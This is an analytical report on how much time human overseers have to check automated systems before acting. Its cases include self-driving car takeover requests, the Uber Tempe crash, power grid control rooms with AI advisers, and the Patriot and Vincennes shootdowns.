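Pilots who receive a collision advisory are already watching their instruments, but a driver whose car has been steering itself may be reading the news when the car issues a takeover request, the signal to resume control. The driver then has to find out what is happening on the road before deciding what to do. The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the automation reaches its limit, which may be the end of a motorway or a collision.

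Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and may get no alert to take over before something goes wrong. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must respond to an alert to take over.

### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets a nominal time for drivers to take over from Level 3 automation. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car along a motorway while the driver does something else. The regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the systems' maximum speed from 60 km/h to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2021).

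The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". While the demand lasts, the car must keep driving, and it switches off whatever the driver was watching on its built-in screens. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brakes to a stop, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand starts before doing so, unless it has a severe fault.

A car approaching a known limit of its automation, such as a motorway exit, must issue a takeover demand early enough to stop before the limit if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres during a ten-second wait for the driver, then needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², the regulation's normal ceiling for this manoeuvre. The demand must therefore come at least 524 metres before the limit, compared with 201 metres at 60 km/h. A car's sensors may not detect an unexpected obstacle half a kilometre away,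 so the car must also be able to brake for one without waiting for the driver.

If nobody answers within the ten seconds, the car stops, so the driver does not have to respond in that time to avoid a crash. But a car stopped in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it, so stopping is only partly safe.

### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. Takeover time was measured from a request to take over, or from the event that called for a response, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, and the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

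They also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which shows how much each change adds or removes:

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed before the request* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
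| Getting a request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Sound added to or replacing a purely visual request* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

Because of the practice effect, many experiments probably underestimate takeover times on the road. A participant may take over several times in an hour, while the owner of a reliable car might do so once in months. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, and only five used real cars.

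Times from road tests are shorter. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) review 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. Using data from one that covers 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, they calculate an average of 1.14 seconds. Part of the difference is probably because people testing prototypes are supposed to be watching the road already, so the average is a poor guide to drivers who have looked away.

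Like the luggage screeners, drivers adjust their pace to the time they have. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues include, drivers saw a 60-second countdown and took over after an average of 19.8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 9.3. In another, drivers braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds. The drivers with the countdown could probably have touched the brake much sooner, but they had time to finish a sentence, put down a phone and check the mirrors first.

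People given more time to take over use more of it, but only up to a point. In a study that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers given 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took over after an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds, respectively. When drivers had 7 seconds or more, over half the time remained, on average, after their first input.

### The slowest drivers

Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer than these averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

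A detail of the 2019 analysis allows a rough estimate of how slow the slowest drivers are. Ten studies reported only a median, so Zhang and colleagues multiplied it by 1.123 to estimate the average. They took this ratio from 14 studies that gave both figures. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, like the crew times in the reactor example, then

average / median = exp(spread² / 2)

and a ratio of 1.123 means a spread of about 0.48. Applying that spread to four of the averages gives these estimates:

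| Situation | Average | Median | 95% of drivers respond within | Slower than 7 s | Slower than 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High urgency | 2.25 s | 2.0 s | 4.4 s | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| All conditions | 2.72 s | 2.4 s | 5.3 s | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Device in hand | 3.61 s | 3.2 s | 7.1 s | 5% | 1% |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s | 3.5 s | 7.8 s | 8% | 1.5% |

The last two columns are the least certain because they depend on the shape of the curve where there are few observations. The slow responses in the bottom row may come from people who saw no need to hurry. Even so, the table suggests that ten seconds is long enough for nearly everyone to make a first input, while seven seconds would be too short for about one in twenty drivers holding a phone.

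Even a small percentage of late responses can mean many failures. If a million cars each made one takeover request a month and 0.2% of drivers took longer than ten seconds to respond, 2,000 cars a month would begin to stop by themselves.

### Hands back on the wheel, but not yet aware

A driver can take the wheel before understanding the traffic situation. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf tested this with 79 people in a simulator (*Is take-over time all that matters?*, 2016). While the car drove itself, some wrote an email, read a news text or watched a video, and a control group had no such task. All of them then had to take over in four non-emergency situations.

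The distracted drivers put their hands back on the wheel as quickly as the control group and took little or no extra time to intervene. But those who had been reading or watching a video strayed about 8 to 9 cm further from the centre of the lane. Zeeb and colleagues concluded that people get their hands ready almost by reflex, but distraction slows their understanding of the situation.

A deviation of 9 cm is not dangerous in itself, since a car 1.8 metres wide centred in a 3.5-metre lane has 85 cm on each side. But the result matters because a log of hand movements would have shown no difference between the two groups, even though one was driving worse. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* similarly criticises studies that time only the physical response and neglect the period when the driver steadies the car.

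It is harder to say when drivers understand the situation again. Many experiments give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, but Liang and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Gold and others in which drivers still had low awareness of the situation even with that much time. Those drivers made their first input after an average of 2.10 seconds when they had five seconds and 2.89 seconds when they had seven. They were therefore in control of the car several seconds before the deadline, but did not fully know what was around it.

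Another study in the review tested how much time should remain after the driver takes over. Of the four intervals it tried, from three to six seconds, four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the limit the researchers had set. A driver with the average takeover time would therefore need almost seven seconds in total, but one who takes five seconds to take over would need nine.

The ten studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend an average time budget of about 8.7 seconds, with 2.65 seconds to take over and a six-second buffer. These recommendations depend partly on which budgets the researchers chose to test. Eight of the ten studies recommended the longest budget they had tried, or an even longer one, and two of those eight had tried only one. The studies show that four or five seconds is often too short, but most cannot show where extra time stops helping. Anyone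 who applies takeover times to another field, as a proposal for a five-second minimum in weapons decisions does, should allow for the buffer as well as the time to the first movement.

If the car asks much earlier, drivers may treat the request as a false alarm and ignore it, just as airline crews might have stopped believing the early collision-avoidance devices. Liang and colleagues hypothesise that results improve as the time budget grows and then slowly decline, but this still needs testing. They would like the car to predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. *When there is no rush to take over* tests a simpler, staged request. A car nearing its motorway exit first gives the driver information, then a warning and finally a command, so the driver has time to look around before the command arrives.

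### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The timings below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

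| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 44 | Operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Label changes to "other"; software predicts that the object will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | Label switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Label changes to "bicycle" |
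| 1.5 | 43.8 | Label changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Label changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| About 1 | about 43 | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Alert sounds as the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Operator turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | Operator brakes |

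The software detected something 5.6 seconds before impact but took another 4.4 seconds to identify the danger. Each time it changed the object's label, it discarded the object's earlier positions, and with them the evidence that the object was moving across the road. It could also predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, which it never did.

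Uber's engineers had programmed the software to delay emergency braking for one second because they were worried about false alarms. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take control, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. In this case, braking within the limit the engineers had set could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually.

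The alert came too late for anyone to stop the car before it hit the pedestrian. Police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92g on that road. At the recorded speeds, braking had to begin at least about 1.1 seconds before impact to avoid hitting the pedestrian, even if the brakes reached full force instantly. The alert sounded 0.9 seconds after that point, so there was no decision window if the window is measured from the alert.

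An attentive driver would not have needed the alert. The NTSB found that the street lighting was good enough to see the pedestrian and that nothing blocked the view. The car was leaving a curve when the radar first detected her, and drivers on a curve do not usually look far outside their lane. The car entered the straight 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin to respond.

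The lower end of that range is probably cautious. The NTSB calculated that a driver had to brake within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight, which is close to the 3.9 seconds minus the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. But a car braking steadily to a halt covers half the distance it would at constant speed in the same time. A calculation based on distance gives the driver about 2.8 seconds, or 2.5 if the brakes took 0.3 seconds to build up. Slowing slightly might also have been enough, by giving the pedestrian more time to get clear.

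The operator had about one second to respond. She had started looking down 6 seconds before impact, so she missed almost all the time she had to stop the car.

About 19 minutes earlier, the software had sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the same operator took control three seconds later. With the same response time before the collision, she would have needed an alert at least 4.1 seconds before impact. At that point the software still classified the pedestrian as a stationary vehicle outside the car's path. Giving the operator more time would have required better predictions, or an alert whenever the software repeatedly changed its classification of an object.

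The Volvo's own safety system could have given an earlier warning, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving because its radar might interfere with Uber's. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's path, its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked automatically at 1.4 seconds. The warning would have left the driver 1.4 seconds to start braking, less than the 2.25-second average for urgent takeovers. Automatic braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 versions and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a separate track test with a dummy, the car also avoided the dummy or slowed sharply.

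### Why the operator was not watching

The operator's phone streamed a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred on the stretch of road where the collision happened on the next lap.

The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed the way Uber had set up the job. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. People notice failures less reliably when failures are rare, so the software's good record made her job harder. About five months before the collision, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video.

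Uber's test cars returned to the road in December 2018 with two people in each and a camera that sent an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. The company also limited drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift. These measures make it more likely that someone is watching when a hazard appears, but they do not make the hazard visible any sooner. So Uber also changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to stop holding back the brakes.

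### Remote operators with several vehicles

Some driverless vehicles have no operator on board and send requests for help to a control centre. A remote operator may answer a question about the scene, suggest a route or steer the vehicle. The operator has usually not been watching that vehicle, so they first have to work out where it is, what it was doing and why it stopped.

The connection also adds a delay. If video takes a quarter of a second to reach the operator and a command takes as long to return, a car travelling at 44 mph moves about 10 metres during that delay. Because the operator would need another 20 seconds to understand the scene, no remote operator could have prevented a collision like the one in Tempe. The vehicle therefore has to avoid sudden hazards itself and call for help only when it can wait safely.

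The number of vehicles per operator then determines how long it waits. Suppose that each vehicle asks for help once an hour, at random, and that the operator spends 45 seconds on each request. The queueing formula used earlier for reviewers gives:

| Vehicles per operator | Chance that the operator is busy | Average wait before they start |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 7.5 seconds |
| 40 | 50% | 22.5 seconds |
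| 60 | 75% | 67.5 seconds |

Teams do much better than operators working alone. If ten operators share 200 vehicles, the ratio is still 20 to one, but fewer than one request in 1,000 has to wait. This advantage disappears when many vehicles need help at once. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and all 200 vehicles request help within a few seconds, the last one waits more than 14 minutes.

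A regulator can learn little about safety from a published ratio of vehicles to operators. It would need to know how often vehicles request help, how long the slowest requests take, how many operators share the queue and what happened on the busiest day. It should also ask where vehicles wait for help, because a vehicle stopped on a level crossing or in front of a fire engine is not in a safe state.

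### Trains and ships

On a fast train, the window for avoiding a collision can close before the driver sees the obstacle. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1.4 km and just over a minute to stop. If the driver can see 600 metres of track, the train will hit a fixed obstacle at about 121 km/h even if the driver brakes instantly. A three-second delay raises that to about 131 km/h. Faster reactions reduce the impact speed a little, but preventing the collision requires a signal or trackside sensor that gives a warning at least 800 metres before the driver could see the obstacle.

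A supervisor of automated trains has more time for other decisions, such as whether a train stopped at a faulty signal may continue. The train can usually wait, and the pressure to decide comes from passengers and the trains behind it. This is a workload deadline, so extra staff can help. A fire on a train in a tunnel is an exception, because waiting makes it worse.

Ships move more slowly and often have much longer windows. If two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each and detect each other six nautical miles apart, they have 12 minutes before they meet. An officer who must begin to turn with two nautical miles left has eight minutes to understand the situation and decide. A remote operator who needed two minutes to make sense of an unfamiliar radar picture could still act in time, provided no other ships needed attention during those eight minutes.

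A long decision window helps only if somebody uses it to check. The NTSB cites the grounding of the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* near Nantucket in June 1995 as an example of complacency about automation. The cable to the ship's GPS antenna had come loose soon after the ship left Bermuda, and the receiver began to estimate its position from its speed and heading. The autopilot followed those estimates for about 34 hours, until the ship was some 17 miles off course. The officers could have found the error at any point by comparing the estimated position with the one from another radio navigation receiver on the bridge, which would have taken less than a minute.

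## Power grid control rooms

Operators in a power grid control room have to make some decisions almost as fast as the one in Tempe, but can take most of a day over others. They keep the current in each of a region's high-voltage lines and the voltage at each substation within limits by switching lines in or out, rearranging connections inside substations, and asking power stations to produce more or less. As a last resort they cut off customers, which the industry calls load shedding.

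Much of the work in a grid control room concerns faults that have not happened yet. Operators try to keep the grid in a state where it could lose any single line, transformer or generator without breaking a limit elsewhere. Contingency analysis software simulates each loss in turn and lists the limits it would break.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* works through a case in which software predicts that losing one line would drop the voltage at a substation to 80% of normal. The operator looks for nearby equipment that could raise the voltage and finds none. The nearest generator is off but available, so the operator asks for it to start. If the voltage would still fall below 92% and no other generator is close, the operator cuts load. The manual used in the study allows 15 minutes for these steps.

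### From a tenth of a second to a day

| Time scale | Typical event | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 seconds | A short circuit on a line | Protection relays, which open the breakers |
| Seconds | Supply and demand drift apart | Automatic controls, with operators watching |
| 5 to 30 minutes | An overloaded line or a low voltage | Operators |
| Hours to a day | A forecast overload | Operators and planners |

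Nobody reviews the decisions in the first row, and software makes many of those in the second. Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission company, has an AI tool that chooses and activates reserve power by itself while operators keep an overview. People review recommendations mainly in the last two rows.

In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) call the point of no return the "Last Time To Decide". For an overloaded line, they count back from when the heated line disconnects automatically.

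Suppose an overload must be cleared within 15 minutes. Operators work with a new snapshot of the grid every five minutes, according to *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* (Marot, 2022), so an overload that starts just after one snapshot may go unnoticed until the next. If the software then takes five minutes to find a remedy, and the operator needs three minutes to arrange the switching by telephone, the operator has two minutes left to check the recommendation. A separate alarm on the line could recover most of the first five minutes.

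Planning further ahead gives operators more time but worse information. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) listened to operators at the Dutch-German transmission company TenneT as they thought aloud. A day ahead, the operators had plenty of time, but different weather forecasts could imply overloads in different places. Close to real time, they knew where the problem was but had to hurry. Recommendations made a day ahead are therefore more prone to confidence failures, while those made during an overload are more prone to timing failures.

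### The 30-minute limit

The stated purpose of the *Transmission Operations* standard from NERC, which writes the reliability standards for North American grids, is to prevent cascading failures by "ensuring prompt action". A North American standard from 2005–06, in a copy held by the energy industry standards body NAESB, required coordinators to bring the grid back within its reliability limits "as soon as possible, but no longer than 30 minutes", cutting load if necessary. Thirty minutes is still the longest time allowed for getting back within the limits that protect against a cascade, and engineers can set a shorter time for a particular limit.

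The manual in the contingency study, written for a simulated grid, has similar figures. Operators have 30 minutes to deal with a predicted voltage above 110% of normal and 15 minutes for one below 92%.

These limits cover the whole response, so the decision window is shorter than the limit and depends on the remedy. Suppose a generator takes 15 minutes to start and cutting load takes two. Under a 30-minute limit, the operator must call for the generator by minute 15 but can cut load as late as minute 28. An operator who spends 20 minutes checking a recommendation to start the generator can then meet the limit only by disconnecting customers.

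### A competition to warn operators in time

In 2021, the French transmission company RTE and its partners ran a competition to build software that operates a grid and warns a human when it predicts its own failure. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results.

Each entry, called an agent, ran a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps. About once a day, an opponent built into the simulation disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours. A line that stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes, disconnected automatically. The agent could respond by switching lines, rearranging substations or changing the output of power stations. It failed if any customers lost power.

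A warning had to identify which of three areas was in trouble. The ideal time to issue it was 35 minutes before the failure, so that an operator could study the problem and make an informed decision. Warnings did not count if they came in the last ten minutes, because that was too late to study the problem, or more than an hour ahead, because they were not selective enough.

An "attention budget" limited how often agents could warn. It held at most three points, each warning used one, and it regained 1.5 points a day. An agent that had used up its budget therefore had to wait 16 hours before it could warn again.

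No human operators took part, so the results show how early the software could predict its own failures but not whether a person could have used the warnings. Marot and colleagues chose the 35 minutes themselves and said that future competitions might adjust the figure.

### Scoring one warning

An agent scored 100 for surviving the week and −200 for failing without a valid warning. If it failed after a valid warning, the printed formula is

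score = 100 × (1 − |35 − minutes of warning| / 25) × area factor

where the area factor is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one. Take a warning that came 40 minutes before the failure and named the wrong area. It was five minutes from the ideal, so its score should be 100 × (1 − 5/25) × 0.67, or about 54. The published table of results gives 64.

The other published scores do not fit the printed formula either, except where the warning came exactly 35 minutes ahead:

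| Minutes of warning | Printed formula, wrong area | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13 | 24 |
| 20 | 27 | 42.7 |
| 35 | 67 | 66.7 |
| 40 | 54 | 64 |
| 45 | 40 | 56 |

All of them fit if the fraction is squared and the area factor is two-thirds. For the 40-minute warning,

100 × (1 − (5/25)²) × 2/3 = 64

The organisers therefore seem to have used a gentler formula than the one they published. This does not change which warnings counted as valid, but it lets readers work out which ones named the right area.

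### What the best agents managed

The two best agents each survived 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Only one of these nine warnings has a score consistent with identifying the right area. Random guessing among three areas would get three of nine right on average, and one or none right about one time in seven. An operator following these warnings would usually have started looking in the wrong part of the grid.

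In six of the seven failures without a valid warning, a warning came ten minutes ahead, one step too late to be valid. Marot and colleagues say that this often happened right after the opponent had disconnected a high-voltage line. In the seventh, the runner-up warned 75 minutes ahead and then had no budget left to warn again. It made a long series of changes to the grid and then failed. The winner got through the same moment with four actions.

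The warnings would have been more useful to an operator who needed less time. The two agents failed 16 times between them. Going by the best-scoring warning before each failure, an operator who needed 20 minutes would have had a valid warning in time for eight of the failures. That number falls to six for an operator who needed 30 minutes and four for one who needed 40. These counts are rough because there were so few failures.

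The winner sent about 0.63 warnings a day, or about 83 over the roughly 132 simulated days it kept the grid running. That is about 17 warnings for each failure it warned of in time. Many of the rest may have been reasonable, since the agent could have been in real danger of failing and then recovered. At 35 minutes per study, checking the warnings would have taken only about 22 minutes a day. The greater risk is that operators learn to expect nothing to happen after a warning.

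Marot and colleagues also tested simple warning rules on two other agents, one that did nothing and one that took corrective action. Both agents failed in all 24 month-long scenarios. A rule that raised a warning when one line was out and another was overloaded successfully warned of 14 of the passive agent's failures and 10 of the active agent's. A second version, which also simulated the loss of further lines, successfully warned of 21 of the passive agent's failures but only 13 of the active agent's.

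An overload during an outage is a good sign that a passive agent will fail. An active agent often fixes the overload, so the same warning is often unnecessary but still counts towards the limit on warnings. The failures that remain have more complicated causes and are harder to predict. With better software, operators may therefore have to step in less often but with less notice.

### An adviser that was slow to read

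The contingency study tested the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT), which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built to recommend remedies for the problems that contingency analysis finds. The researchers described it as an early prototype. The only participant was new to the simulated grid and had one day of training. He solved seven scenarios with and without ACAT, on different days.

The published completion times have no unit, but they are presumably seconds:

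| Scenario | Without ACAT | With ACAT | Tried first |
|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage in the north (easy) | 591 | 0* | Without |
| High voltage in the west (easy) | 462 | 103 | Not stated |
| Overloaded lines (easy) | 417 | 630 | With |
| Lost transformer, overload in the south (medium) | 468 | 918 | Without |
| Risk of voltage collapse (medium) | 605 | 721 | With |
| Voltage collapse in the west (medium) | 289 | 148 | With |
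| Possible total blackout (hard) | 560 | 746 | With |

*He solved this one from memory.

He was slower with ACAT in four scenarios, but he had tried three of those with ACAT first. He may have been faster without it in those three because he had already seen the problem. ACAT had no statistically significant effect on completion time.

The medium scenarios with the lost transformer and the voltage collapse in the west are more informative, because practice should have made his second attempt at each one faster, but it was slower. In the lost transformer scenario, he had already solved the problem without ACAT but took almost twice as long with it. At 918 seconds, he would have missed a 15-minute limit by 18 seconds. His second solution needed much smaller changes to the grid than his first, so the extra time may have led to a better answer.

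In the second, he used ACAT first and was still faster. He tested a plan that cleared every violation, but on the live console he skipped one of its steps because he was confident that a single action would be enough. The violations that remained were larger than those after his attempt without ACAT. If completion time were the only measure, this overconfident mistake would be counted as a success for the tool.

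The participant said reading ACAT's advice took longer than solving the problem without it. The tool identified places by number, but operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could judge it. It also recommended load shedding too often. He solved every scenario without cutting any load, and he avoided the tool in many of the trials where it was available. Replacing the numbers with names would make the advice quicker to check without affecting its quality.

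### AI advice in control rooms today

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in transmission control rooms as "still in its infancy". One of the first tools in use is TenneT's GridOptions, which recommends switching actions to prevent overloads forecast for the next 24 hours. It shows operators several strategies to compare, rather than a single proposal to accept or reject.

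Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested GridOptions with all eight of its users, senior operators at TenneT. In the control room, each operator worked through 11 small tasks. Four needed no help, and nobody failed a task. Three operators then used the tool freely while the researchers recorded them. These three rated their workload at zero on a scale of 0 to 100 and the tool's usability at about 92.

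The study does not report how long the operators took, and it never gave them a poor recommendation. Viebahn and colleagues say that further tests could include one, and that a more stressful situation might give different results. The recordings show that operators sometimes skipped the substation drawing that shows exactly what to switch, because they already knew the actions. Skipping it saves time, but the operator might miss a mistake in the switching plan.

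The EU project AI4REALNET is building AI assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, said the team planned to bring the parts of its system together at RTE in April 2026 and to continue until March 2027. CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes the project's methods for evaluating workload, trust and user experience, but no operator decision times from the project appear to have been published.

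Argonne National Laboratory in the United States has tested GridMind, an assistant that uses large language models, on standard grid models. The laboratory reported consistently correct results, but its tests measured the software's accuracy, speed and reliability, not how long operators took to check the answers.

No published study appears to have measured how long grid operators spend on AI recommendations in live service. Any review time a company claims for its control room is therefore nominal unless the company has measured it.

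### North America, 2003: an hour without alarms

Two large blackouts show how differently a grid can fail. The investigators did not blame AI for either.

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. A joint US–Canadian task force traced the start of the blackout to Ohio. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software in the control room of the utility FirstEnergy stopped working, and the operators did not realise it for more than an hour. Three major lines then touched trees and disconnected, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. When a fourth line disconnected at 16:06, the failure began to spread out of control, and most of the affected area was dark by 16:13.

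The FirstEnergy operators had an hour between the loss of the first line and the fourth. The task force concluded that cutting at least 1,500 to 2,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 might have prevented the blackout. Nobody did so, which was a large-scale error of omission. Neighbouring grid operators had telephoned about signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's own screens showed no alarms.

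Even the 30-minute limit would not have protected an operator who started counting when the third line was lost, because the fourth was lost 24 minutes later.

An operator might hesitate over a correct recommendation to cut 1,500 megawatts of load, because doing so means deliberately disconnecting hundreds of thousands of people. But the blackout cut off about 61,800 megawatts, roughly 41 times as much. If the harm is proportional to the power lost, and cutting load is sure to prevent a blackout of that size, then cutting is worthwhile once the chance of the blackout exceeds about 2.4%, far below the point at which a collapse looks likely.

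NERC later considered the report on the blackout when it proposed new standards for monitoring the grid in real time.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: 90 seconds at the end

On 28 April 2025, at 12:33, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission companies. Its expert panel found no single cause. ENTSO-E (2026) lists factors including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators in Spain that quickly reduced their output or disconnected. The fast rise in voltage led more generators to disconnect.

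Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the voltage in Spain became more variable from about 09:00 that day but did not vary significantly until shortly after 10:30. The significant variations began two hours before the collapse, which may have been long enough to study the problem and prepare a response. But an operator cannot tell from unstable voltage whether or when a blackout is coming, so software that recommended drastic action at 10:30 would have needed good evidence to persuade anyone.

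The last phase was far too short for a person to check anything. Starting at 12:32:57, generators supplying 2.2 gigawatts disconnected within 20 seconds, according to the early ENTSO-E timeline quoted in Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. The grid's frequency fell, and automatic systems began to cut off customers. Protection devices then disconnected the lines to France. The whole cascade took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

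Excluding the scenario he remembered, the ACAT study participant's fastest solution took 103 seconds, on an easy problem that he knew was coming. At that speed, an operator in Spain who received a perfect recommendation at 12:32:57 would have finished after the blackout began.

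## Air defence and targeting

An air defence crew must decide while a defensive missile can still stop the aircraft or missile flying towards its ship. Like an operator facing a collapsing grid, the crew cannot choose this deadline. For staff who pick targets for an attack, their own organisation usually sets the deadline, because a building on a list will still be there after another ten minutes of checking. Exceptions include a mobile launcher that is about to fire or drive away.

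### The Tornado over Kuwait

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down an RAF Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which had access to the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

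The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft are meant to answer, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The symbol made the classification look more certain than it was. The classification rules covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, not just the threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The crew's IFF check seemed to confirm the symbol but added little evidence, because the software had already used the lack of a reply to classify the track. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did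 not display.

The crew could not easily get independent evidence of the aircraft's identity. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have stopped the aircraft from sending that code too. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

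The crew could also have waited. The inquiry found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Ministry's summary does not give the time this would have taken, so it does not show whether the new label would have appeared within the minute. Waiting also went against the crew's training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms.

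Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, which argues for a five-second minimum before lethal engagements, puts the window from detection to impact at less than ten seconds. The Ministry's figure of about one minute is more reliable because it comes from the inquiry. The difference matters because a minute is long enough for a useful check if a crew has something independent to check against.

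### Seven minutes aboard the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its way from Bandar Abbas to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The ship was fighting a gun battle with Iranian small boats at the time. It carried Aegis, a system that combines radar tracking, displays and missile control. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the events from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony:

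| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | Operator reports a military IFF code, and the crew starts calling the aircraft an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28 | about 7,000 | Ship announces that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
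| 06:52 | 20 | about 10,000 | Captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports that the aircraft is descending begin late in this minute |
| 06:54:05 | about 11.5 | about 12,400 | Captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 | 12,950 | First missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 | Missile hits |

The investigators calculated that Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, which is the decision window as defined here. General George Crist, who reviewed their report as head of US Central Command, put the "actual decision window" at less than one minute, when the aircraft was approaching ten miles. His figure is closer to the time Rogers spent on the aircraft, because Rogers was also directing the gun battle and dealing with a jammed gun.

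A crew member labelled the airliner "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain, based largely on one momentary IFF reply containing a military code. An operator had selected the airliner as it took off but left his IFF equipment set to the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, so the code may have come from an aircraft on the ground. When a colleague queried the airliner again, he received only a code that both civilian and military aircraft use. The label stayed on the screen with no indication of how weak the evidence for it was.

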